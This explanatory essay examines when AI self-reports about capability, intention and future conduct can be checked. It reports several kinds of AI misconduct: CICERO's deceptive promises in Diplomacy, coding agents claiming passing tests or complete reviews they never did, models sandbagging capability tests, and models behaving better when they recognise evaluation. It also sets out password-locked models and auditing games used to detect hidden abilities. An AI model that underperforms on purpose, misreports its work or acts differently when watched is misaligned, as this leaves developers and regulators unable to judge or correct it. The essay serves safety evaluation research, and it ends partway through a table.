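# AI self-reports about intentions, capabilities and future conduct that cannot be checked against known facts

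## The rule against misleading overseers and the statements it is hard to apply to

A self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about its own capabilities, intentions or future conduct, such as "I cannot do this task" or "I would never do that". Developers and regulators can ask a system whether it is dangerous, and scientists have proposed a rule against systems that give misleading answers. The rule is easy to apply when someone can check the answer, but often nobody can, because the answer is about what the system could do, would do or wants, and no record shows whether it is true.

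The proposal came out of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, which describes the meeting in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. Four prohibit an AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increasing its own power, substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks. The fifth rules out any system that can consistently mislead the people who design or regulate it about its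 "likelihood or capability" to cross the other four.

This wording covers a system's ability to cause consistent misunderstanding. One false answer would therefore not breach the clause, but a system able to mislead its overseers might breach it before ever doing so. The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a later call for developers to demonstrate this to their domestic authorities.

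Capability, in the clause, is what a system can do when its performance is drawn out in a specified way. Likelihood is close to what researchers call propensity, which is how often a system acts in a given way in a given kind of situation. An evaluator can ask a system about both, for example whether it could copy itself to another machine and whether it would. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) quote the clause in *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers*, where they argue that developers should treat this sort of deception as a separate risk category because a system that misleads its developers about its capabilities or propensities also takes away their means of finding its other dangers.

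*AI Deception*, a brief published by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board on 19 March 2026, uses wider wording than the Beijing clause. It defines deception as misleading others about what a system "knows, intends, or can do". This explicitly includes intentions, which the Beijing clause covers only indirectly, through its reference to likelihood. The brief also separates deception from ordinary mistakes and from hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that AI systems sometimes produce with no apparent purpose.

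### Where a self-report comes from

The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. The developer sets these values by training the model on huge amounts of text until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To produce an answer, software runs the model repeatedly, each time choosing the next word at random according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can yield "I cannot" on one run and "I can" on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence about the model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) makes the general point that behaviour varies by model, prompt and context, so researchers have to sample repeatedly across all three.

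Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how a model behaves, done after the first and much larger round. In one common form, people or other AI models rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. In *AI Deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, Park and colleagues (2023) warn that this can favour convincing answers over honest ones. The warning applies to self-reports too. A model may produce "I have no goals of my own" because raters liked such sentences, whether or not it is true.

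Many current models also write out some reasoning before the final answer, called the chain of thought, which developers can read for signs of trouble. According to Duan and colleagues, models often state a deceptive intention there, but training that penalises bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it. A language model that can also open files and run commands is called an agent.

### A definition that needs no theory of machine minds

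Under traditional definitions, a liar asserts what he believes to be false and wants the listener to believe it. Whether an AI system believes or wants anything is disputed, so Park and colleagues leave out both requirements. They define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others", as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. To apply this definition, an observer checks whether people regularly come away with false beliefs, and whether the pattern makes sense as a way of winning a game, pleasing a user or achieving whatever else the training rewarded. The definition is close to purely behavioural, meaning based only on outputs and their effects, but the second check requires a judgement about what the system's training was driving it towards.

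One of Park and colleagues' examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to protect England if anyone invaded there, then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues could call the promise deceptive without deciding whether CICERO had a mind, because the order of the messages in the game transcript ruled out a later change of plan.

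The behavioural definition appeals to an adjudicator, someone who has to decide whether a system broke a rule, because the adjudicator can reach the same verdict whichever view of machine belief is right. Park and colleagues review the competing views. Functionalists identify a belief by the role it plays in the system's behaviour, and many of them could grant beliefs to current AI systems. Representationalists require inner representations with particular features. Other researchers see only role-play, or word prediction without understanding. The definition also fits the demand in *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by members of its council on the future of AI, that the behaviour behind any red line should be "well-defined and measurable". Duan and colleagues adopt the same kind of definition, as do Chen and colleagues (2025) in a newer survey, *AI Deception*.

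The definition has weaknesses. In a later version of their text, Park and colleagues concede that "systematic" is subjective, and they offer the definition more as a guide than as a standard that anyone could apply consistently. It is also very broad. They count imitation as deception, so a model counts as deceptive when it repeats a myth from its training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

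Under this definition, an observer no longer has to know what the system believes. The bigger difficulty for self-reports is that the observer still needs the facts to tell whether the belief the system induced in the listener is false.

### Checking a report against a log

A self-report is simple to check when the facts are available. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote "All tests pass" in its report. Software tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check that it gives the right result. The session log contained twelve actions. The agent read files in some of them, and every command it executed was a text search over the test files, so it never ran the tests.

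An adjudicator would first fix the claim, which is that the agent ran the tests and they passed. Next comes the ground truth, a fact that someone can establish independently of the statement. Here it is the log. The adjudicator then compares the two and marks the claim as failed. (Strictly, the log refutes only the part about running the tests. The tests might still pass if somebody ran them.)

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The researchers classed the final response in these incomplete runs as misleading if the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, which required no inference about intent. By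 this measure, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading response.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Rates depend heavily on the task. Parikh gave agents small repositories and one-line instructions, then looked for runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. In most of the fourteen set-ups he tried, the agent never did any of these.

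Even here, the log is not always enough. Yang and colleagues also collected 395 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. They could not classify what had gone wrong in 56 of these cases because the records did not establish the state of the work.

Reading a log without the agent's report can also mislead. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a small model working on programming tasks that a contradictory test had made impossible. In one batch of twelve runs, a label based only on the log marked nine as falsely "done". In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit in its report.

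It can also be unclear what the agent believed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* allows that an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce this uncertainty by making sure the agent receives the relevant facts before it reports, for example through an error message showing that a file does not exist. If the agent then claims to have downloaded the file, its claim contradicts information it already had. On long tasks, the deception rate of one model, GPT 5.6-Sol, rose from 1.5% under neutral instructions to 47.8% when the researchers added pressure, incentives or similar inducements. Having information is not quite the same as believing it, since a model can misread an error message. It is a reasonable stand-in for belief, but it is available here only because the experimenters supplied the facts.

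### Three statements without a record to settle them

Suppose an evaluator is examining a model before release, with the Beijing red lines in mind, and the model produces these three statements:

- **A:** "I cannot solve these problems."
- **B:** "I would not copy myself to another server if I had the chance."
- **C:** "I have no goal beyond this task."

Statement A is about capability, B about likelihood, and C about what the UN Board calls intentions. All three would reassure the evaluator but could be false.

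For A, the evaluator does have a log to consult. Suppose the problems are hard hacking exercises and the model has failed every one. The failures are consistent with A, but they are equally consistent with a model that could solve the exercises given better instructions or tools, or with one that is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a capability test. A success would count against A, while further failures would leave it open, so it is far easier to show with this test that A is false than that it is true. How much an evaluator can conclude from the failures depends on how hard someone has tried to get the model to succeed.

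B describes an event that has not happened, under a condition that has not arisen, so no log of past work can contain it. The evaluator might stage the opportunity by leaving a server open and watching, but Duan and colleagues cite causal evidence that models behave better when they believe they are under evaluation. A model that leaves the staged server alone may have recognised the test. Sampling also makes a model's behaviour vary between runs. If the model copies itself in one run out of a thousand, the adjudicator has to decide whether "I would not" was false or a little too strong. B is a flat denial, whereas the Beijing clause concerns likelihood, which comes in degrees.

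For C, the test stalls at the second step because it is unclear what kind of fact would serve as ground truth. A log of actions might suggest a further goal if the model kept doing things the task did not call for, and a chain of thought might mention one. But the absence of such evidence would not show that the model had no further goal. The behavioural definition of deception was meant to avoid disputes about the system's mind, but it cannot avoid them here, because C is itself a claim about the system's goals, and the functionalist and the representationalist may disagree about whether the system has any.

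CICERO's promise to England resembles B because it is a statement about future conduct. Park and colleagues could judge the promise because CICERO had already sent Germany a message with the opposite plan. An evaluator judging B will not usually have such a message.

### Clearing the misleading and condemning the mistaken

An adjudicator who cannot check a statement may clear a system that misleads or condemn one that is merely wrong. In the first case, the evaluator might accept A, and the developer might then release a model with dangerous skills and without the safeguards those skills call for. In the second, a model might falsely deny an ability because its training text described older and weaker models, with no intent to mislead.

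A false self-report is strategic misreporting if it contradicts what the system believes and the system makes it because of its expected effect on the listener. It is an honest error if it contradicts nothing the system believes. Park and colleagues draw a related distinction between a truthful model, whose outputs are true, and an honest one, whose outputs match its internal representations of the world. They note that truthfulness is easier to test, since evaluators can compare an output with the facts. Evaluators often cannot make that comparison for A, B and C.

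Duan and colleagues observe that it is often unclear whether a misleading output comes from the pursuit of a goal, an erroneous belief or random variation, and that developers end up acting on false beliefs in every case. One could argue from this that the distinction between these causes hardly matters. That seems right as a point about harm, because a developer who wrongly thinks a model harmless is in the same position however the mistake came about.

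This point is less convincing as a guide to what to do next, and Duan and colleagues themselves treat strategic deception as the more serious case, because a system pursuing a goal may adapt to evade detection. Better testing should expose an honest error but may only change what an adaptive system hides. The UN Board's definition requires the distinction between deception and error anyway, since it excludes ordinary mistakes, whereas Park and colleagues' wider definition includes some falsehoods that a model merely picked up from its training text.

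An adjudicator who accepted every uncheckable self-report would never condemn a mistaken system, but would clear every misleading one. Rejecting all such reports would catch every misleading system and condemn the mistaken ones too. Any rule between those extremes has to start from what would make A, B or C true.

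## What would make each kind of self-report true or false

### "I cannot"

Statement A, "I cannot solve these problems", may be true in one sense and false in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. At the service line, with a racquet and a ball, she has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. Miles from a court and without a racquet, she lacks the specific ability but still has the general one, because she has learned to serve and has done it many times.

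A language model in a plain chat window is often like the player without a racquet. If it can't run commands, it lacks the specific ability to solve the hacking exercises, so in that sense A is true. It may still have the general ability, which worries the evaluator because somebody may supply the tools after release.

The simplest analysis of ability, that being able to do something means you would do it if you tried, has counterexamples in both directions. A good golfer who misses an easy putt was still able to make it, so a failed attempt does not prove inability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so in an ordinary sense he is unable to take one.

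A model trained to refuse hacking requests is a little like Lehrer's imagined self. It might solve hacking exercises if it attempted them, but it never attempts them. In conversation, most people would accept "I cannot" from such a model. An evaluator should be stricter, because anyone with access to the model's weights can often train the refusal away.

Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues amended the conditional in 2017. On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an agent can do something if at least one action is practically available to her such that she would do the thing if she tried that action. For a language model, the natural counterpart of an available action is a method of drawing out its performance, such as clearer instructions, better tools, more attempts or further training. Capability elicitation is the search through such methods for the best performance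 the model can give. The two claims then come out as follows:

- "I can" is true if the model would succeed under at least one available method.
- "I cannot" is true if the model would fail under every available method.

One success therefore refutes "I cannot". Fifty failures under fifty methods do not prove it, because the fifty-first might work.

Mandelkern and colleagues do not say what makes an action practically available. If any amount of further training counts, almost every "I cannot" from an AI system is false, since a developer could train the model on the solutions to these very problems. But that training would give the model a new ability rather than reveal one it already had. A usable version of A has to say that no method on a specified list, within a specified budget, gets the model to solve the problems. An evaluator can try every method on a finite list, although each may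 still succeed only in a rare run.

The rule that one success is enough must also allow for luck. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, but only in what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the simple sense. An intentional ability requires some control over the result. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of ability. Guessing would produce ten correct answers in a row about once in a million attempts.

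Romy Jaster gives a more demanding account, on which an agent has an ability only if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. By that standard, a model that solves an exercise once in a hundred attempts may truthfully say that it can't solve it. This seems to make it too easy to truthfully deny having a dangerous skill, at least when an attacker can easily repeat attempts and recognise a success. At a success rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

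Jaster's account is more helpful on sandbagging. It judges ability only by situations in which the agent intends to succeed, so a model's failures bear on A only if the model was trying. A sandbagging model would conceal that it was not trying.

### "I would not", when the occasion never comes

B was "I would not copy myself to another server if I had the chance." The statement "I will not copy myself during this session" is simpler because it is an unconditional forecast, and someone can check it by reading the log after the session ends. B is conditional, and if the model never gets the chance, it is not obvious that anything makes B true or false.

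Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular philosophical account of such statements in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the account as a comparison of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. The statement "if this glass had dropped, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in all the worlds where it drops and everything else stays as close as possible to the actual world.

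In Stalnaker's theory, there is always a single closest world. The model either copies itself in that world or doesn't, so either "it would" or "it would not" has to be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Lewis allows several worlds to be equally close. If the model copies itself in some of them but not in others, both statements are false.

The standard example concerns two composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A world in which both are Italian seems no closer to the actual world than one in which both are French. Lewis therefore denies both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. *Talking about worlds* notes that Lewis concedes this sounds like a contradiction. Schaffer describes Stalnaker's answer, supervaluation, on which a statement is true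 if it holds on every acceptable way of selecting the closest world, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. So if the closest worlds are split, B is false on Lewis's theory and indeterminate on Stalnaker's, and an adjudicator deciding whether a system made a false statement would reach a different verdict under each.

In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz raise a deeper difficulty for excluded middle. They imagine a hundred identical, fair and truly random coins that nobody ever flips. If exactly one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" is true of each coin, then presumably some would have landed heads and others tails, though nothing about the coins would explain the difference. It is also hard to see how anyone could find out, even in principle, which coins were which.

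Supporters of excluded middle reply that ordinary speech supports their view. People who doubt that a coin would have landed heads seem to mean that it would not have. Todd and colleagues find the same pattern with "should". "I don't think you should leave" usually conveys that you should stay, but nobody concludes from this that every act is either required or forbidden. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* goes further and disputes that such conditionals have objective truth values.

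A language model is partly like the coins because it samples its output using random numbers. These numbers usually come from a deterministic program, so an engineer may be able to reproduce a run by reusing its starting number. But if an opportunity never arose, nothing determines which starting number the software would have used.

### Replacing the flat denial with a rate

One solution is to include the probability in the statement. "If this model had the opportunity, the probability that it would copy itself is one in a thousand" can be true even if nothing settles how one particular run would have gone. Philosophers of science have developed accounts of conditionals that use probabilities in this way, but they disagree about when a plain "would" statement is true. Hannes Leitgeb counts it as true when the probability is high enough. Alan Hájek requires a probability of one, and accepts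 that most everyday conditionals are therefore false. On Hájek's view, B is false of nearly every sampled model, because sampling gives a great many continuations a nonzero probability.

Leitgeb's view makes more statements true, but statements that are each true by its standard can be jointly improbable. Suppose a model would meet a thousand independent opportunities over a month, with a 99.9% chance of holding back each time. "I would not do it at the first opportunity" is then true by Leitgeb's standard, and so is the same claim about each of the others. But "I would not do it at any of them" has a probability of only about 37%. A developer who relied on the thousand separate assurances would greatly overestimate the chance that the model holds back all month.

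A developer can measure a rate of this kind in a language model with an ordinary experiment, by running one version a thousand times from the same text, leaving the server open each time, and counting how often it copies itself. The rate is mostly a theoretical idea for people, because nobody can put the same person back into the same situation with no memory of the last time.

If the model copies itself in none of the runs, the rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 0.3%, a thousand runs would include no copying about 5% of the time, so the result rules out much higher rates fairly well and lower ones poorly. If the same situation arose a million times in use, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 copyings. As a claim about rates, B becomes something like "in this situation I copy myself in fewer than one run in 300", which an evaluator can test. The count does not show what the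 model would have done with one unused opportunity, just as knowing that a coin is fair does not show how a toss that never happened would have landed. This matters little for the Beijing red lines, which concern likelihood anyway.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment establishes the rate only for the situation the developer ran, with that version of the model. Adding a detail to the condition can change whether a conditional is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three statements that can all be true together: someone would have won a race if she were an Olympic athlete, would have lost if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, and would have won if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg racing snails.

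Similarly, a model might not copy itself to an open server on an ordinary afternoon, but do so after reading that the developer plans to replace it. On the Lewis and Stalnaker account, the copying does not make B false if the ordinary afternoon is the closest case. An evaluator who wants to know what the model would do when threatened with replacement has to include that threat in the question. A new version of the model needs a new count, even if the situation is the same.

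### Tests that change the result

Repeating the experiment does not help if the test itself affects the behaviour. Philosophers met this problem in their work on dispositions, which are tendencies a thing can have without ever showing them, like the fragility of a glass that nobody drops. In 1994 C. B. Martin published counterexamples to the obvious analysis, which is that a thing has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way under a certain condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes these counterexamples.

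Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it will conclude that it was live all along. On a reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire dead whenever something is about to touch it. Philosophers now call a disposition finkish if the conditions that would trigger it can also create or remove it. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives the everyday example of a flammable object that somebody drenches with water as soon as a flame comes near.

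The interference can also come from inside the agent. Kittle (2015) recounts Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man with an internal property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. This is closer to evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, the staged opportunity suppresses the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

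Such a model may be more like a wrapped glass than a reverse-cycle wire. Packing material stops a glass from breaking but leaves it just as fragile, which philosophers call masking. A model's adjustable values normally stay the same during a test, so whatever in them would cause copying when a server is open is presumably still there, and recognising the test interrupts the process.

The difference between finks and masks matters because Lewis's repair of the simple analysis handles finks better. In 1997 he proposed that an object has a disposition if it has some internal property that would, together with the relevant condition, cause the behaviour if the condition arose and the object kept the property for long enough. On this account the reverse-cycle wire is disposed to conduct, since it would do so if it kept its free electrons. The wrapped glass keeps its structure when struck and still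 does not break, so the account seems to imply that it isn't fragile.

Lewis suggested handling masks by specifying the condition more precisely, and Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen take a similar approach. The wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. This works well for B, because "I would not copy myself when the situation looks like a test" and "I would not copy myself when nothing suggests a test" are separate claims. If the model recognizes a staged opportunity as a test, its behavior there is evidence only about the first claim.

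A test can also produce behaviour that the system has no tendency to show. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot who hates styrofoam and will tear the dish apart when he hears it. The dish would break if struck, although it isn't fragile. Similarly, a staged scenario might read so much like a story about an escaping AI that the model just continues the story. So evaluators have reason to doubt a bad result from a staged test as well as a good one.

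### Stating an intention and predicting an action

The sentence "I will report any security hole I find" may be a prediction or an expression of intention. Elizabeth Anscombe drew this distinction in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, which the speaker would support with evidence, such as feeling ill. "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker would support with reasons for walking.

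The two kinds of self-report also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man buys, the record is mistaken, but if the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) applies this idea, which philosophers call direction of fit, to AI systems. A belief-like state is supposed to match the world and should change if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to change to match a desire-like state.

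An expression of intention is therefore sincere or insincere when the speaker makes it, whatever happens later. A model might sincerely promise to report security holes but run out of time before writing the report. Another might make the same promise while planning to keep quiet, then report a hole anyway because its session has run so long that the plan is no longer in the text it can read. Someone who judged each model's sincerity from a log of what it eventually did would be wrong about both.

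B can be read as a prediction or as an expression of a conditional intention. As a prediction, it is false if the model copies itself often enough when it has the chance. As an expression of intention, it is insincere if the model has no such intention, even if it never copies itself. Counting the runs in which the model copies itself tests the prediction but is at most indirect evidence about the intention.

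C, "I have no goal beyond this task", denies that a certain kind of state exists in the system, rather than predicting anything or expressing an intention. In his draft paper, Thormann defines goal-like states in a way that could let us say what would make this denial true or false before we settle whether the system has a mind. He calls these states g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for "generalised"). A g-belief and a g-desire together cause behaviour that tends to bring about the desired thing if the belief is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one while keeping the other the same leads to different behaviour. The states must exist because a designer intended them to play this role, or because they proved useful in training.

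A thermostat meets the definition in a very limited way, because it responds to a measured temperature and a target temperature, and either can vary without the other. A table doesn't meet it because, although its legs have a function, it cannot respond flexibly to anything. By this standard, C is false if the model has a g-desire aimed at something other than the task.

Whether C is true also depends on which goals count. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* gives most weight to high-level goals that stay stable across contexts, but it allows that current models may have inconsistent preferences that only certain contexts activate. For example, a model might try to keep itself running only when a document mentions its replacement. During an unrelated programming task, C could then be true of the goals guiding the model at that moment but false of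 the model as a whole.

Researchers who think a language model only role-plays could accept that the character it plays has a further goal but deny that the model itself has one. C would then be true if "I" refers to the model. The evaluator would have little reason to feel safer, because the character's goal would still shape what the system does.

### Sorting statements by how far anyone can check them

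Some self-reports are unchecked only because nobody has looked at the evidence, which exists or soon will. Others are hard to check because settling them would take a lot of work or special access. A few are uncheckable in principle, meaning no evidence anyone could gather would settle them. The same sentence can belong to different classes depending on how whoever is judging it interprets it.

| Statement | What it might mean | How far anyone can check it |
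|---|---|---|
| A | I failed all of these problems in this session. | Unchecked until someone reads the log |
| A | No method on an agreed list, within an agreed budget, gets me to solve them. | Costly |
| A | No method of any kind would get me to solve them. | One success can refute it, but no evidence can prove it |
| B | I will not copy myself during this session. | Unchecked until the session ends and someone reads the log |
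| B | This version copies itself in fewer than one in 300 runs of this situation. | Costly |
| B | On one particular occasion, which never came, I would have held back. | Uncheckable in principle, unless the rate is very close to zero or one |
| C | No state in this system plays the role of a further goal. | Costly, by methods that researchers still dispute |
| C | I have a mind, and it wants nothing beyond this task. | Possibly uncheckable in principle, since nobody agrees on what would count as evidence |

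In their most useful readings, A and B take a lot of work to check. So does C, given a definition like Thormann's. As with A, finding one further goal would then refute C, but searching and finding none would not prove it. Without such a definition, C is the closest of the three to being uncheckable in principle.

Sorting self-reports this way is helpful mainly because it shows how often the wording makes a report untestable. An evaluator who is told "I would never do that" can ask how often the AI would do it in a particular situation, and the answer will be a claim that somebody can test.

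### Strategic misreporting, honest error and stock phrases

If the evaluator finds a method under which the model solves the exercises, then A was false, but this does not yet explain why the model said it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading outputs partly by how goal-directed they are, with strategic deception at the most goal-directed end.

Definitions of deception based only on behaviour have trouble separating it from honest mistakes. In Thormann's example, Mary believes on a Monday that it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. When John laughs at her, she shows him the phone to stop him belittling her, and he comes to believe her. Christian Tarsney has proposed counting a statement as deceptive if it tends to move the listener away from what he would believe with all the relevant information and time to think. Mary's statement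 fits this definition, although she was only mistaken. The same is true of a language model that repeats a myth from its training text.

Thormann requires more for strategic deception: the system must have a g-belief that the statement is false, a g-desire that the listener believe it, and a g-belief that making the statement will have this effect. A would meet these conditions only if the model represented itself as able to solve the exercises, aimed to make the evaluator think it could not, and treated saying "I cannot" as a means to that. The g-belief that the statement is false corresponds to what we can call a contrary belief, which the system holds when it makes the statement.

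A model may mislead people for a benign reason. In one of Apollo Research's examples, a model underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities so that its designers will release it, because it wants to be helpful to users. Apollo Research's definition also doesn't require the speaker to believe that the statement is false, partly because someone can mislead others while only suspecting that it is. This is a fair objection to a strict reading of the requirement, since a model that gives itself an 80% chance of solving the exercises and flatly says "I cannot" is hardly making an honest error.

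A false stock phrase that a model picked up in training, such as "As an AI, I cannot do that", does not fit well as either an honest error or strategic misreporting. If the system has no belief about whether the phrase is true, it is technically an honest error. If the system in some sense holds a contrary belief but produces the phrase out of habit, without regard to its effect on the listener, it is still not strategic misreporting. Apollo Research similarly would not call sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, strategic without evidence that it serves a goal.

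Each explanation leads an evaluator to expect something different:

- **Strategic misreporting** needs evidence of a contrary belief, such as a success with the same kind of exercise earlier in the session. It also needs evidence that the expected effect mattered. The evaluator could keep the exercises the same and change what depends on the answer, for example by telling some copies that a capable model will not be released and others that capability makes no difference.
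- **Honest error** should show up in the rest of the model's conduct. A model that wrongly takes itself to be incapable should look for help with the exercises even when it would gain from solving them alone, and it should revise the claim after seeing its own correct solution.
- **A stock phrase** should depend on the wording of the question more than on the facts or the stakes. The model may say "I cannot" and solve the exercise in the next paragraph, or repeat the sentence after seeing proof that it can.

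None of these signs is decisive. Even a self-report that changes with the stakes might be a reflex. An opossum feigns death when a predator is near, and this misleads the predator, but the opossum need not have any belief about what the predator thinks. Training could give a model a similar reflex, so that words like "release decision" make it more likely to say "I cannot".

Thormann's account suggests a further test, because a strategic deceiver can fit its statements to what a listener knows much more flexibly than a reflex can. The evaluator could tell some copies of the model that she has watched it solve such exercises before, and tell others that she has not. If the model claims inability only to the uninformed evaluator, and does so across many unfamiliar ways of presenting the situation, a reflex becomes a less convincing explanation. If it claims inability in both cases, the result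 is weaker evidence for a reflex, because a clumsy deceiver might also repeat its claim to someone who knows better.

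## Claims of inability and what capability elicitation shows

An evaluator who doubts statement A, "I cannot solve these problems", can try to get the model to solve them. She will usually start with methods that take little effort and leave the model unchanged, then move on to training, which changes it. A higher score means something different depending on the method used.

### From better prompts to further training

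The easiest elicitation step is to reword the instructions. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, to test whether a model can translate French words, it is reasonable to tell it to imitate a professional translator, but not to give it a French-English dictionary.

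If a model starts solving hacking exercises after a fair change to the prompt's wording, it could solve them all along, and the claim that it couldn't was false. Small rises in its score are hard to interpret, because an evaluator who tries many prompts will see some by luck. With sixteen independent prompts, each with a 5% chance of a spurious rise, the chance of at least one is 56%.

The next step is to provide tools, such as a command line. A rise in performance then shows what the model and the tools can do together, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know. But a tool that does the hard part, such as a program that already contains the attack, is more like the dictionary.

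She can also let the model try many times. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) divides a model's possible behaviours into basins, tails and barriers. The model produces behaviours in a basin reliably. Behaviours in a tail are rare on any one attempt but turn up over many, and behaviours behind a barrier require a series of unlikely steps. If the model solves an exercise on its 200th attempt, the solution was in a tail, and no training took place that could have put it there. Whether this makes A false depends on how many attempts A allows, and on whether a blind guess could have done as well.

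The last step is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions written by a person or another model. An evaluator who has no solutions but can grade answers may instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Either method can bring out an ability that prompting did not, but it might also teach the model a new one. A higher score after training therefore shows that the model can solve the exercises now, but not whether its earlier claim of inability was true.

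### Password-locked models

To test how well these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. An ordinary model gives them no baseline because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, sandbagging is relative to a capability that may itself be unknown. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password showed how much ability a model was hiding, so they could measure how much of it each method recovered without the password.

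On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

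The results were worse when the demonstrations were poor. Training on solutions from a weaker model raised performance above that model's level, but often left it far below what the password would have unlocked. Evaluators will face the same problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who can write demonstrations for it. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak model, so it produced too few good answers to reward.

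In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation techniques on their own password-locked models. Their online summary ranks fine-tuning first. Putting solved examples in the prompt and writing the opening words of the model's answer both worked moderately well. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, was ineffective.

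A later method may have changed that last conclusion. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), researchers set a few internal quantities to the values they take when a model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance in eleven password-locked models. However, the method needs an example of honest performance to copy. The right adjustment also depended on how the researchers had made the model sandbag, which an outside evaluator would not know.

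### Five models and two teams

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute, working with FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, tested whether people who had not been told could find out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people each. The red team prepared five models, some sandbagging and the rest benign, and chose the tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

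A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password, which proved that it still had the ability. Benign models had to stay within five points of the original models' scores. The red team could give any model odd habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team gave its verdict on each model as a probability that the model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team made | Sandbagging? | Credence without training | Credence with training |
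|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A large Llama model that imitated a much smaller one on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | The same large model, underperforming only on hacking exercises, with a habit of double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A model with Oak's odd habits and no hidden ability | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A model that sometimes switched languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
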